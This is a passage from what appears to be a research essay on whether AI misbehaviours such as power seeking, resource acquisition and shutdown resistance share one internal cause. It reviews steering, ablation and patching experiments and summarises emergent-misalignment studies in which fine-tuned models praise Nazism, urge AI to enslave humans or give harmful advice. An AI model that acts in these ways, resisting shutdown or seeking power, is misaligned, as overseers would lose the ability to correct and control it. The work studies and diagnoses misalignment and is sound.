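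*Interpretable Causal Graphical Models for Equilibrium Systems with Confounding* (Teh, Sadeghi and Soo, 2026) builds on a causal reading of such links that Lauritzen and Richardson proposed in 2002. In this reading, arrows represent influence from one group of variables to another, and links without arrows connect variables within a group that have reached equilibrium. Lauritzen and Richardson also gave a formula for interventions, which *On a hypergraph probabilistic graphical model* (2018) turns into a procedure on the graph. Any pattern that contradicts the forced value gets a probability of zero. In the chain, this leaves the four patterns that include resource acquisition, and rescaling their probabilities to add up to 1 gives 0.690 again.

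A language model may not meet these conditions. Within one forward pass, earlier layers influence later ones but not the reverse, so couplings there can't be symmetric. Behaviors can influence each other in both directions through text the model rereads, but a short task may end before they settle. The exact figures are therefore illustrations. The qualitative prediction that forcing a behavior changes whatever is downstream of it requires much weaker assumptions.

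One-way links can also produce the chain's eight probabilities, but they respond differently to forcing. The table gives the probabilities of the other two behaviors when the developers force one on.

| Forced on | Two-way chain | Power seeking → resources → shutdown resistance | Resources drive both neighbors | Latent variables only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power seeking | resources 0.670, shutdown 0.539 | resources 0.670, shutdown 0.539 | resources 0.405, shutdown 0.417 | resources 0.405, shutdown 0.417 |
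| Resource acquisition | power 0.690, shutdown 0.690 | power 0.417, shutdown 0.690 | power 0.690, shutdown 0.690 | power 0.417, shutdown 0.417 |
| Shutdown resistance | resources 0.670, power 0.539 | resources 0.405, power 0.417 | resources 0.405, power 0.417 | resources 0.405, power 0.417 |

The three rows together separate all four arrangements, but no single row does. A developer who forced only power seeking and saw no effect on the other behaviors might conclude that all three had a latent cause, when resource acquisition was driving the other two.

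### Perturbing each behavior in turn

Biologists use this design to work out which genes regulate which. They disturb one gene, measure all the others, and repeat this for each gene. *Perturbation graphs, invariant prediction and causal relations in psychology* (Waldorp, Kossakowski and van der Maas, 2021) applies the method to psychology. If the causal arrows between variables don't form loops, intervening on one variable changes another only if a chain of arrows leads from the first to the second. The resulting map of effects doesn't distinguish direct causes from indirect ones. It would include an arrow from power seeking to shutdown resistance even if power seeking affected shutdown resistance only through resource acquisition.

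A common shortcut is to delete an arrow if the correlation it stands for is weaker than every link on some longer route. Waldorp and colleagues show that this can delete a real causal arrow. In their example, one variable affects another directly, with a strength of −0.1, and along two indirect routes, each with two links of −0.2. The indirect routes contribute +0.08 in total, so the overall correlation is −0.02, and the shortcut deletes the direct arrow.

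One recommended method is to look for a set of causes that predicts a variable in the same way in every condition. If resource acquisition is the only direct cause of shutdown resistance, the relation between the two should be the same whether the developers left the model alone or forced it to seek power. The search has to try every combination of possible causes, which limits it to about 30 variables.

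Waldorp and colleagues tried the method on people's attitudes to meat. Participants rated 11 statements, such as that meat production harms the environment. They then read a scenario aimed at one statement and rated all 11 again, with a new scenario for each statement. Seven of the attitudes ended up with at least one link. For example, thinking that eating meat is wrong led to support for a meat tax, which led to guilt.

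These links are tentative. Waldorp and colleagues treated the analysis as exploratory and did not correct for running many tests. They also found a loop between guilt and the belief that animals are inferior, although their main derivations rule out loops. A scenario about the meat industry's carbon emissions, followed by a question about how this affects one's attitude to eating meat, could easily shift a person's general view of meat, which would move several ratings together even if none influenced another.

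The method allows both hard and soft interventions. A hard intervention, such as patching in a fixed value, fully determines a variable. A soft one, such as steering, changes the variable, but its usual causes still affect it. Eberhardt and Scheines examine this distinction in detail in *Interventions and Causal Inference*.

A weaker push produces a smaller spillover, so the developers should compare the spillover with the change in the behavior they pushed. In the two-way chain, every 10-point rise in the rate of resource acquisition raises shutdown resistance by 4.6 points. If steering raised resource acquisition only from 40% to 45% of runs, the expected spillover would be 2.3 points, and a few hundred runs would probably be too few to detect it.

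### Predictions for six experiments

The chain concerns pushes on single behaviors. Access to a model's internals allows several other experiments, for which the three accounts predict different results.

| Experiment | Latent cause | Network | Separate causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a shared component | Every behavior weakens according to its loading | Every behavior weakens if the component is a hub; a network of direct links may have no such component | No component affects every behavior, apart from general skills that all of them need |
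| Push one behavior's own representation | Only that behavior changes | Its neighbors change too, and then their neighbors | Only that behavior changes |
| Hold the shared component fixed while pushing one behavior | Only that behavior changes | Spillover through a hub stops; spillover through direct links continues | Only that behavior changes |
| Withdraw a push | The behaviors return to normal when the latent variable does | Strongly coupled behaviors can keep one another going | The pushed behavior returns to normal |
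| Exchange parts between copies trained on different behaviors | A part from any copy affects every behavior | The part brings its own behavior, and others follow through the couplings | The part affects only the behavior its copy learned |
| Change a coupling | There is no coupling to change | Correlations weaken along every path that uses the link | There is no coupling to change |

Directly changing one behavior can provide evidence against a network of interacting behaviors, which predicts that other behaviors will change too. It can't distinguish a latent cause from separate causes, because both predict that the other behaviors will stay the same. To distinguish those two, the developers need to remove a shared component or swap parts between copies of the model.

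An exchange also needs another step to tell a latent cause from a network. Suppose the developers move a part from the copy that learned to seek power into an ordinary copy, and all three behaviors increase. The part might carry a general appetite, or it might carry only power seeking, which then encourages the other two. The developers could repeat the exchange while holding the state for power seeking at its ordinary value. If the other two behaviors still increase, the part affects them by a route that doesn't depend on power seeking, as a general appetite would.

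Slow recovery after a push is also ambiguous, because a latent variable may be slow to return to normal, for instance if the model estimates its own character from a log full of requests for power. The developers would need to know whether the variable had recovered before they attributed the slow recovery to couplings between behaviors.

Changing a coupling gives clear evidence only when the change is selective. *Estimating Causal Effects on Psychological Networks Using Item Response Theory* separates a treatment's effect on a network's state (the overall level of the behaviors) from its effect on the network's strength (how closely they connect). It estimates both by fitting item response models, which the equivalence described earlier makes possible. Because of the same equivalence, a general change in strength can also be described as a change in a latent-variable model. For example,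 doubling every coupling corresponds to multiplying every loading by 1.41. Weakening only one link is much harder to describe as a change in a single cause.

If the behaviors have separate causes, as this account holds, the judge's scores can still make steering one behavior appear to change another. If steering toward power seeking also makes the model's tone more aggressive, a judge may rate the model as more resistant to shutdown even though it shuts down when asked. Where possible, the developers should measure behavior by recorded actions, such as whether the process stopped.

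### Brain lesions and general ability

A brain lesion is the closest thing to an ablation in people. *Testing the structure of human cognitive ability* (Protzko and Colom, 2021) uses lesions to test explanations of why mental abilities correlate. Protzko and Colom report that damage to one small area of the cortex impairs particular abilities and leaves the others intact. They conclude that this contradicts network models and mutualism, in which the loss of one ability should spread to others. The finding fits models in which each ability depends on both a general factor and something more specific, because a lesion can damage the specific part alone.

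This is evidence against strong couplings between adult abilities, but weaker evidence against mutualism. In the simulation with 16 abilities described earlier, lowering one ability's limit reduces each of the others by only about a sixth as much as it reduces that ability. A study of patients could miss effects of that size. The couplings also act while abilities grow, so they might have had their effect long before the injury.

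Some brain lesions lower general ability. *Multivariate Lesion Behavior Mapping of General Cognitive Ability* describes maps that relate the location of damage to test performance. In a new group of 101 stroke patients, the general ability scores predicted from these maps had a correlation of 0.42 with the observed scores. The study presents this as support for working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind while using it, as a key mechanism behind general ability.

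But a lesion that lowers every score has more than one explanation. Working memory might help people develop all their abilities, which would make it a cause in Spearman's sense. Or every test might demand it, so that a patient who can still reason fails a reasoning test because they lose track of the question. Ablations in language models are ambiguous in the same way.

### A cause, a hub or a late step

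Suppose the developers find a direction whose removal stops power seeking, resource acquisition and shutdown resistance. That direction could have any of three roles, so this result alone doesn't show that it is the latent cause.

- It could be an upstream cause, such as an appetite for control that drives the three behaviors.
- It could be a hub. Each behavior raises its activity, and its activity raises each behavior.
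- It could be a late step. The model forms each intention separately, and all of them need this direction to become actions, perhaps because it helps the model issue commands.

The proof that networks and latent variable models are equivalent gives a probability to every combination of latent variables $\theta$ and behaviors $x$. At least two processes produce exactly those probabilities, which is why a cause and a hub are so hard to tell apart. In one, $\theta$ is a cause, and the model draws $\theta$ first and then each behavior given $\theta$. In the other, $\theta$ is a hub, and the model repeatedly draws $\theta$ from a normal distribution centered on half the weighted sum of the current behaviors, then draws new behaviors given $\theta$.

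Even if the developers located $\theta$ inside the model and recorded it in every run, they could not tell from the recordings whether it was a cause or a hub. In both cases, $\theta$ would correlate with every behavior, and the behaviors would be independent of one another among runs with the same value of $\theta$.

Suppressing $\theta$ doesn't distinguish a cause from a hub either. In the chain, the first latent variable averages −1.44 in runs where none of the behaviors occurs, and the second averages 0. If the developers hold them at these values, power seeking and shutdown resistance each fall to 7% of runs and resource acquisition to 3%. These figures are the same whether $\theta$ is a cause or a hub, because the behaviors depend on it in the same way in both cases.

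The two accounts make different predictions when the developers force a behavior and leave $\theta$ free. With resource acquisition forced on, shutdown resistance stays at 0.417 if $\theta$ is a cause and rises to 0.690 if $\theta$ is a hub. As a check, the developers can hold both latent variables at zero while forcing resource acquisition on or off. In the hub model, shutdown resistance is then 0.450 either way, because resource acquisition affects it only through the latent variables.

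To identify a late step, the developers need to measure each behavior's internal state separately from the action. If the direction only helps the model carry out its intentions, removing it will stop the model from delaying a shutdown, but the state that normally comes before the delay will still appear. Two experiments therefore separate the three roles. In one, the developers change the shared component and measure the behaviors' states. In the other, they change one behavior's state and measure the shared component.

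| Role of the component | Push the component: do the behaviors' states change? | Push one behavior's state: does the component change? |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream cause | Yes | No |
| Hub | Yes | Yes |
| Late step | No | Usually yes |

A late step that is always active may not respond in the second experiment. It still differs from a cause and a hub, because pushing it does not change the behaviors' states.

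A simpler check is whether removing the component also stops harmless behaviors. If the model can no longer run any command, the component is probably a general step. If harmless behaviors survive, the component still may not be the latent cause, because a late step could also be specific to misconduct. For example, all three behaviors might require the model to override an instruction at the last moment.

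The order of computation complicates both experiments. A component at layer 20 can't affect a state at layer 10 in the same forward pass, so a hub might look like a late step if the developers measure only that pass. They need to follow the effects over several tokens.

When the model writes freely, one behavior can affect others through the text the model produces. For example, removing a late step keeps the model from asking for administrator rights, so the log never mentions them, and the internal states for the other behaviors may weaken on later passes. To check for this, the developers can run the experiment once with the text fixed in advance and once with the model writing freely. An effect that appears only in the second run passes through what the model writes.

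### Fat-handed and soft interventions

These predictions assume that the developers change only what they mean to change. Eronen (2018), in *Causal Discovery and the Problem of Psychological Interventions*, argues that this is rarely possible in psychology. Interventions on people tend to be both fat-handed, meaning they change several variables at once, and soft, meaning they don't fully control the variable they target. Eronen finds no existing conceptual tools for drawing causal conclusions from interventions of this kind.

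Eronen adds that researchers can realistically hold other causes fixed only for groups, by comparing treated people with untreated ones. The result may not describe any person in those groups. For example, a treatment could raise a symptom in half of the patients and lower it by the same amount in the other half, so that the average effect is zero.

Access to a model's internals largely removes this second problem, since the developers can test the same copy with and without a change. With patching, they can also make hard interventions and see exactly which activations they altered. But they may not know what those activations represent, so the intervention may still be fat-handed.

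### When interventions identify a latent variable

In *Intervention and Identifiability in Latent Variable Modelling*, Romeijn and Williamson (2018) ask what an intervention reveals if researchers already accept that a latent variable exists. In their example, depression causes both fear and loathing, and each of the three is either present or absent. The model has five unknowns: how common depression is, and how common fear and loathing each are with and without it. The data supply only three independent frequencies, so infinitely many sets of values fit.

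The on-or-off appetite described earlier has the same problem if the developers score only power seeking and shutdown resistance. The appetite might be on in 50% of runs and raise the rate of each behavior from 10% to 80%. Or it might be on in 30% of runs and raise each rate from 22% to 98%. Either way, both behaviors occur in about 32.5% of runs and neither occurs in about 42.5%.

Suppose a treatment makes the appetite less common, and each behavior falls from 45% to 24% of runs. Both behaviors should then occur together in 13.6% of runs under the first set of values and 7.2% under the second. The treatment adds one unknown, the new frequency of the appetite, and three new frequencies in the data, so there are now six unknowns and six observed frequencies. Romeijn and Williamson prove that, apart from some extreme cases, any solution is unique up to swapping the labels "on" and "off". Researchers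 settle the labels by assuming that the treatment reduced the latent variable, without needing to know by how much.

The result assumes that the latent variable causes the behaviors and that the treatment doesn't change how often each behavior occurs when that variable is present or when it is absent. Romeijn and Williamson call an intervention non-modular if it alters causal relationships as well as its target. Steering would be non-modular if it reduced the appetite but also made the model more likely to rent servers at any given level of appetite. Romeijn and Williamson do allow "ham-fisted" interventions, their term for fat-handed ones, as long as the other variables affected aren't causes of the behaviors.

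A successful fit to two behaviors before and after an intervention gives little support to the latent-cause account, because the fit assumes that account. A third behavior makes a better test, because the model then has eight unknowns and must match 14 independent frequencies, which leaves six constraints that the data could violate. A failure would still not show whether the behaviors influenced one another or the intervention was non-modular.

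Interventions may also fail to determine which latent variables to use. When a model has two or more latent variables, researchers can combine them into new ones that fit the data equally well. Romeijn and Williamson call this the rotation problem. For example, rotating the chain's two overlapping appetites, described earlier, by 45 degrees gives the general appetite and the contrast.

Suppose a language model stores both variables in a single plane of its activations. Steering along one of the overlapping appetites is the same as steering along an equal mixture of the general appetite and the contrast. The two descriptions therefore predict the same result for any steering within the plane, and for removing the whole plane. The developers would need other evidence to distinguish them, such as an earlier component that changes only one of the variables.

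### Directions that mix several things

A single number can combine several causes. *Well Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* discusses total cholesterol, which includes both HDL, which protects against heart disease, and LDL, which promotes it. Raising the total by a given amount could therefore help or harm the patient, depending on which kind increased. The ambiguity would remain even in a perfectly controlled experiment.

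A direction found by difference in means can have the same fault. Texts in which a model seeks power may also be longer, more technical and more confident than the comparison texts, and the direction may combine all these differences. The developers could test this by producing the same activity along the direction in several ways, such as patching in activations from different kinds of run. If the effects differ, the direction doesn't represent a single cause.

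Overlap between the directions for two behaviors is harder to handle. If both behaviors depend on a general appetite, the overlap may be that appetite, and subtracting it before pushing would remove the latent cause from the experiment. It is better for the developers to push along the overlap alone, and then along what is left of each direction. The latent-cause account predicts that pushing along the overlap changes both behaviors, and that pushing along each remainder changes only the corresponding behavior.

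### Pushes that fail and activations that never occur

A push may have no effect because of the context. In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, Shafran and Geva break the effect of a small push into three factors:

$$\text{change in expression} \approx \sigma_p(Jv)\;\sigma_p(r)\;\mathrm{Corr}_p(r, Jv).$$

$v$ is the push, $Jv$ is the change it causes in the model's score for each possible next token, and $r$ marks the tokens that express the concept. The standard deviations $\sigma_p$ and the correlation weight each token by its current probability. The first factor, capacity, measures how much the push affects the output. Responsiveness is low when the context gives the concept's tokens almost no probability. Alignment measures whether the push favors the concept's tokens over others.

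In tests with 50 concepts on four models, low capacity cut the effect by 84% and low responsiveness by 95%. Low alignment could reverse the effect, so that pushing toward a concept made that concept less likely. While the text stayed fluent, about 94.5% of the added probability went to the 2.5% of tokens that were already most likely.

If the developers amplify power seeking while the model writes a shopping list, shutdown resistance won't increase, because nothing in the context concerns a shutdown. They should first amplify shutdown resistance along its own direction in the same context. If that has no effect, the lack of spillover from power seeking to shutdown resistance is uninformative.

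Pushing harder is a poor solution. Shafran and Geva found that pushes strong enough to promote unlikely tokens usually made the text less fluent, though two of the four models still mostly produced likely tokens. A strong push may put the model into a state it never reaches on its own, and what it does next may have little to do with its normal behavior.

Ablation can create unnatural states too. If an appetite is on in half of runs and off in the rest, replacing it with its average sets it halfway, a value that occurs in no run. Patching in a value from a real run avoids this, but can still produce an impossible combination, such as the internal state from a run where an administrator granted rights, paired with a log in which the administrator refused them.

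### Backup components

Ablation has another problem, which researchers call self-repair. After an experimenter removes one component, later components may partly compensate for the loss.

Suppose one attention head adds 4 points to the model's score for delaying a shutdown and a later head adds 1, for a total of 5. If developers ablate the first head, the later head adds 4 instead of 1, so the total falls only to 4 and they might conclude that the first head hardly matters. If they also patch in the later head's ordinary output, the total falls to 1, a drop equal to the first head's full contribution of 4.

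Self-repair can make a latent cause look like separate causes. If backup components can sustain shutdown resistance but not power seeking, removing a shared appetite would stop only power seeking. Holding later components at their ordinary values would show the appetite's direct effect on both behaviors, but it would also block any effect that normally passes through those components. The developers therefore need to run the experiment both with the backups active, to see how the altered model would behave in use, and without them, to see what the removed component was contributing before.

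## Does one internal component carry the whole set of behaviors?

Emergent misalignment is the best-studied case of many behaviors changing together in a language model. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security hole. They then asked it eight open-ended questions unrelated to code. The original model never gave misaligned answers, but the fine-tuned model did 20% of the time. It wrote that AI should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology and recommended crimes. With GPT-4.1, the rate rose to about 50%.

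Models trained on insecure code mostly still refused openly harmful requests, and models trained to accept such requests did not become broadly misaligned. Refusal therefore seems to depend on something other than what causes the broad misalignment. Misaligned answers also became more common when the questions asked for a reply formatted as code. Betley and colleagues conclude that the behaviors "seem to be interlinked", which leaves open whether one component links them.

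### Persona features

Wang and colleagues looked for such a component in GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features. They ran the model on 44 prompts before and after fine-tuning and ranked the features by how much their average activity rose. They then steered the original model with each of the top 1,000. After adjusting the steering strengths so that no more than 10% of answers were incoherent, they kept the ten features that produced the most misalignment.

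The strongest of the ten was the "toxic persona" feature. In ordinary text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. In chats, it activates on prompts that tell the model to play a character who ignores the rules. Steering toward this feature made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and steering away from it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

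Wang and colleagues also tested why training on bad advice would strengthen this feature. Steering the original model toward the feature, without any training, improved its predictions of the answers in every bad-advice dataset and worsened them in almost all the good-advice ones. Since training favors changes that improve predictions, training on bad advice would tend to increase the feature's activity directly, and the broader misbehavior could follow.

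However, the ten features had different effects. The toxic persona feature increased recommendations of illegal acts but not factual errors, whereas a feature for sarcasm and satire did increase factual errors. Each fine-tuning dataset activated its own mixture of features, and no fine-tuned model's pattern of misbehavior matched the pattern produced by any single feature. These differences, like those among the fine-tuned copies described earlier, fit several overlapping causes better than one. Still, the ten directions resemble one another more than random features do, so the autoencoder might have split one broad variable into several.

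Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the search in four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. From a pool of strongly changed features, they selected 126 whose descriptions suggested a connection to misconduct or safety, and 25 of these caused misalignment when steered. Steering the strongest, a "harmful jailbreak persona" in Gemma 3 27B, produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning the same model on bad advice. Steering random features from the same pool almost never caused misalignment, so disturbing the activations does not generally have this effect.

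Again, the features differed in their effects. On the same prompt, one of the three strongest features in Gemma 2 produced a wish for worldwide worship, another produced rigid rules about gender, and the third produced calls for mass mobilization. The features that caused the most misalignment were also not always the best at suppressing it. One Gemma 2 feature reduced misalignment to about 1% in all three fine-tuned versions, but the feature that induced the most misalignment in the model did not do so in all three.

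Suppressing a behavior by steering a feature is weak evidence that the feature causes the behavior. Steering Gemma 2 toward a feature for polite expressions of uncertainty cut misalignment from 27.5% to 1.25%. A lack of polite hedging probably didn't cause the misalignment, so steering a feature can apparently suppress misalignment even when the feature isn't its source.

### Tracing the features to web text

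If these features exist before fine-tuning, earlier training must have produced them. Vetter and colleagues used data attribution, which links a property of a model to the kind of text that may have produced it. They searched a million web documents for the 1,000 that most strongly activated each of 23 features. Some features responded to fictional villains or to accounts of domination and abuse, and others to irony or mockery on almost any topic.

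They then fine-tuned models on documents of this kind. Training on the human-written text did not produce coherent misalignment, even after they cleaned it up and paired it with suitable questions. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, in a model that gave incoherent answers 32% of the time. They also had another language model write new questions and answers inspired by the documents. Training on these raised Gemma 3's misalignment rate to 10.4%, with about 10% of answers incoherent. The misalignment rate was 4.0% after training on questions and answers inspired by random documents.

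Both the content and its form therefore matter. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning might attach an existing persona to the Assistant, and that examples of an assistant answering questions would do this more efficiently than a web page about a villain. They cannot show that the documents created the features, because the models' training data is not public and a document can activate a feature without having helped to form it.

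### A subspace found before fine-tuning

Both studies chose features by comparing misaligned models with aligned ones. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, instead located a component in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any misalignment training, then tested that same component. A subspace is the set of all mixtures of a few directions. For example, the mixtures of two directions form a plane.

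The model first wrote an answer under neutral instructions. It then read this answer twice, once after a prompt that described the author as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt that described them as carefully cautious. The answer was identical both times, so the difference in activations came from the prompts. Nadaf did this for medicine, finance, sports and code, and in each domain kept the four directions that captured most of the difference.

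To compare two of these subspaces, let the columns of $U_a$ and $U_b$ be four perpendicular directions of length 1 that span each one. Their overlap is

$$\Omega = \tfrac14\,\lVert U_a^\top U_b\rVert_F^2,$$

the sum of the squared cosines between the two sets of directions, divided by four. It is 1 if the subspaces coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. The average across pairs of domains was 0.513, which is 657 times the value for random subspaces. That ratio is so large mainly because random subspaces barely overlap in a space of 5,120 dimensions. Put more plainly, about half of each domain's subspace is shared with another domain's.

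A reckless author might write in a different style, so the component shared by the four persona subspaces might reflect only style. To test this, Nadaf also extracted subspaces for style contrasts such as formal and casual writing. The component shared by the persona subspaces had an overlap of only 0.182 with the one shared by the style subspaces, so it is mostly distinct from style.

Nadaf found the subspace without using examples of broad misalignment, which reduces the risk of averaging several misbehaviors together and calling the result their cause. But the prompts described the author in broad terms such as "reckless" and "harmful", so the subspace could still combine several traits.

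### Removing and injecting the subspace

Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on risky financial advice while removing the persona subspace from its activations at layers 18, 24 and 30 of 48. If the columns of $Q$ are the subspace's directions at one of these layers, the operation is

$$h' = h - QQ^\top h.$$

Nadaf removed the subspace during training but not during testing, so the test measured what the weights had learned. After ordinary fine-tuning, 27.7% of answers were misaligned. After training with the subspace removed, none of 2,100 answers were. Removing a random subspace of the same size instead resulted in a rate of 27.5%.

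One weakness of the random control is that a random set of four directions carries very little of the model's activity, while the persona subspace carries much more. Removing some other heavily used subspace might also have disrupted the training, and Nadaf did not test this. The persona subspace's overlap with a direction associated with the Assistant character seems unlikely to explain the result, because misalignment still fell to zero when Nadaf left that direction in place.

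For the opposite test, Nadaf added the subspace's leading direction to the original model at the same three layers, without fine-tuning. Strength in this table is a fraction of the activation vector's typical length.

| Strength | Misaligned, persona direction | Misaligned, random direction | Coherent, persona direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100% |
| 0.15 | 0.3% | 0.0% | 100% |
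| 0.20 | 5.6% | 0.0% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 19.8% | 0.0% | 100% |
| 0.30 | 45.4% | 0.0% | 98.1% |
| 0.50 | 5.4% | 1.6% | 4.7% |

An answer counts as misaligned only if it is coherent, so the misalignment rate drops sharply at a strength of 0.50, where the model rarely writes coherent answers. Of the few coherent answers at that strength, 87% were misaligned.

This is the best evidence here for a single variable, because one direction at each of three layers produced more misalignment than fine-tuning did. However, removing the subspace from an already misaligned model reduced the rate only from 27.9% to 17.7%. Either fine-tuning had created other routes to misalignment, or removal at three layers is a weaker intervention after training.

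Nadaf also tested whether the model treats bad training data as evidence about the data's author, as the persona selection model implies. If it does, bad advice in four fields should be stronger evidence of a bad author than the same amount in one. The results support this idea weakly. Training on four fields together raised the log probability of misaligned answers by 12.6 more than adding up the weight changes from four separate models did. But this difference changed sign when Nadaf also counted changes in the probability of aligned answers, and a judge found no reliable increase in misaligned answers over training on a single field.

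### Why blocking the weight changes did nothing

Removing the subspace from the activations during training prevented misalignment, but preventing the weights from changing along it did not. Nadaf tested this restriction with a version of fine-tuning that changed only the matrices through which each block writes its output. The misalignment rate was 26.6% with the restriction and 26.7% without it.

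The arithmetic of a single matrix suggests how this could happen. If a block with weights $W$ receives input $x$ and writes $Wx$ to the residual stream, a small change in its output is approximately

$$\Delta(Wx) \approx \Delta W\,x + W\,\Delta x.$$

The restriction removes the part of $\Delta W\,x$ that lies along the persona subspace, but it doesn't constrain $W\,\Delta x$. Training can still change what an earlier block writes in other directions, and a later block that already writes to the persona subspace will respond to the changed input. The model can therefore use the persona more often without learning a new way to write to that subspace.

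### Three weight edits that failed

Nadaf next tried deleting the component directly from the weights. These three tests measured the probability the model gave to fixed misaligned and aligned answers, without having it generate new ones.

The first edit targeted a general tendency toward misalignment, after subtracting the directions that the model uses to portray fictional villains. Deleting what was left lowered the model's preference for misaligned answers by 0.23 in log probability and its ability to portray a bad character by 0.46. The difference between the two drops could have been due to chance, so the result gave no evidence that developers could remove the tendency and keep the ability.

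The second edit changed three published models with emergent misalignment by subtracting the part of their weight changes that lay along the persona subspace. This part made up only 0.3% of the total change. The edit did not reliably reduce broad misalignment in any of the three models more than it reduced the narrow behavior the model had been trained on.

For the third, Nadaf deleted the subspace from the output matrices of layers 18, 24 and 30 in the original model, then re-injected the persona direction. The preference for misaligned answers again began to rise clearly at a strength of 0.15, then rose slightly faster than before. This result is less surprising because the injection adds the direction straight to the activations, bypassing the edited matrices. The injection therefore mainly tests whether later layers still respond.

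Nadaf then ran a more informative check, repeating the original search in the edited model. About 97% of the persona component found this way lay inside the subspace that the edit was supposed to have cleared. Nadaf describes the component as having re-formed there, but no training followed the edit, so the weights had not changed since. The residual stream at layer 30 contains the outputs of about 60 blocks, and the edit changed only six of them. If all the blocks contributed equally to the persona component, roughly nine-tenths of it would remain.

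The same problem would arise with the appetite for control in the running example. Developers might find its direction at layer 20 and delete it from that layer's weights, but earlier layers could keep supplying it. They can find where a variable is visible in the activations without knowing which weights produce it.

Other weight edits might still work, because all three failed attempts used the same simple method to translate directions in the activations into weight changes. The weight changes in the published misaligned models were concentrated in a different set of directions. Preventing fine-tuning from using these directions lowered the preference for misaligned answers by 0.54, compared with 0.15 for a random restriction, and reduced the model's ability to portray a bad character by more than half. Nadaf did not try deleting these directions after training.

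### What removal may have prevented

The model trained without the persona subspace did not learn to give risky financial advice either. It gave such advice on none of the finance questions, compared with 90% after ordinary fine-tuning. Nadaf had required the two rates to stay within five percentage points of each other.

One explanation is that reckless financial advice is itself part of the broader disposition, so removing a latent cause of that disposition would prevent the advice too. But the removal might instead have prevented the model from learning anything from the bad examples, leaving it no narrow lesson to generalize. Or it might have removed the model's ability to represent any bad character. The same removal left a model trained on good advice behaving as trained, but this does not settle which explanation is right, because the score for good advice rises with any general improvement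 in alignment.

The evidence is also narrow. All of Nadaf's results come from one model with 14 billion parameters. In that model, training on insecure code produced misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2% of the time, and training on the same code with an educational purpose produced them 4.5 to 8.0% of the time, so Nadaf did not reproduce the contrast that Betley and colleagues had found. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that emergent misalignment and its reversal can depend on superficial features of the training data, such as answer length, and reported only limited evidence of a stable internal signature.

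Other work is evidence against a single component for all misalignment. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) studied a related effect, in which harmless training data leads to misalignment, and found different directions for different domains. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) and *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compare copies with emergent misalignment to address a separate question, whether those copies share a component.

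### Upstream cause, hub or late step

Adding the persona direction to a well-behaved model produced coherent and often malicious answers. This makes it less likely that the direction is a late step that only helps a model carry out intentions it has already formed, because a well-behaved model should have had no harmful intentions to carry out. The direction also responded to a description of the author while the model read neutral text, before any misconduct had occurred. It could still be a late step if the well-behaved model forms harmful intentions that it normally suppresses, and the injection releases them.

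These results don't show whether the component is an upstream cause of the behaviors or a hub in a network of them. To find out, researchers would have to amplify the internal state behind one behavior, such as deception, and check whether activity in the persona subspace rises. Wang, Vetter, Nadaf and their colleagues all intervened on the component and measured the effect on the behaviors instead.

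## Do separately fine-tuned copies rely on the same component?

Nadaf removed and injected the persona subspace in a single model. Researchers can test whether such a component is common to broad misalignment or specific to one kind of training by training many copies of one model differently and comparing what changed inside them. No study of people can do this, because even identical twins, who start with the same genes, each grow up only once, and nobody can move part of one twin's brain into the other.

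Suppose one copy became misaligned after training on bad medical advice and another after training on insecure code. If a single variable causes the broad misalignment in both, a direction found in the medical copy should reduce misbehavior when researchers remove it from the code copy, and cause misbehavior when they add it to a well-behaved copy. If the causes are separate, the direction should carry only what the medical copy learned. Even if both interventions work as the single-variable account predicts, the network account could still be true, because the shared component could be a hub or could produce one behavior that triggers the others.

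### A direction common to copies trained on bad advice

Soligo, Turner and colleagues first claimed that separately fine-tuned copies converge on a similar misalignment direction in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned copies of one Qwen2.5 model on different narrow datasets and computed a misalignment direction in each by difference in means. According to Nadaf's summary, the directions from different copies had cosines above 0.8 in all but four layers. Removing one copy's direction at every layer cut its misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%. Removing the same direction from copies trained on other data with other LoRA settings reduced their misalignment by 90% and 78%.

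Simple geometry accounts for much of this success. Let $v$ be a copy's own direction, $u$ the direction taken from another copy, both of length 1, and $c$ the cosine between them. After the removal of $u$, the part of $v$ that remains along $v$ is

$$v\cdot\big(v-(v\cdot u)\,u\big) = 1-c^2.$$

With a cosine of 0.8, removing the borrowed direction also removes 64% of the activity along the copy's own.

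High cosines can be misleading, however, because a model's activations vary much more along some directions than others. Suppose their standard deviation is 10 along one axis and 1 along another. The directions (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98. If we whiten them, dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation, they become (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are perpendicular. In *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) whitened directions from copies trained on risky financial advice and on extreme-sports advice, and the cosine fell from 0.57 to 0.04.

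Nadaf measured how three published copies, trained on medical, financial and sports advice, differed internally from the original model. After subtracting a direction common to all three, the changes still had a similarity of 0.90. Copies with random LoRA matrices of matching size reached only 0.11, which gives some reassurance that arbitrary changes to the same model don't produce this much agreement.

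### Three shared attention heads

A shared direction shows that the copies' activations changed similarly, but not which parts of the model caused the change. Haseeb and Tahir, in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for those parts in three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, again trained on harmful medical, financial and sports advice. They patched the output of one attention head from a copy into the original model and measured how far this moved the state at layer 23 toward that copy's misalignment direction. They repeated this for all 368 heads in the earlier layers and kept the five with the largest effect for each copy.

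Three heads appeared in all three lists. If each list were drawn at random, the expected number of shared heads would be $5^3/368^2$, or less than 0.001. The ranking depends on what fine-tuning did, because patching in a head whose output had not changed would have no effect. But the copies were less independent than the calculation assumes, because Haseeb and Tahir defined the direction in every copy using the same 50 pairs of answers, all written by the medical copy, and used the same random seed for all three training runs.

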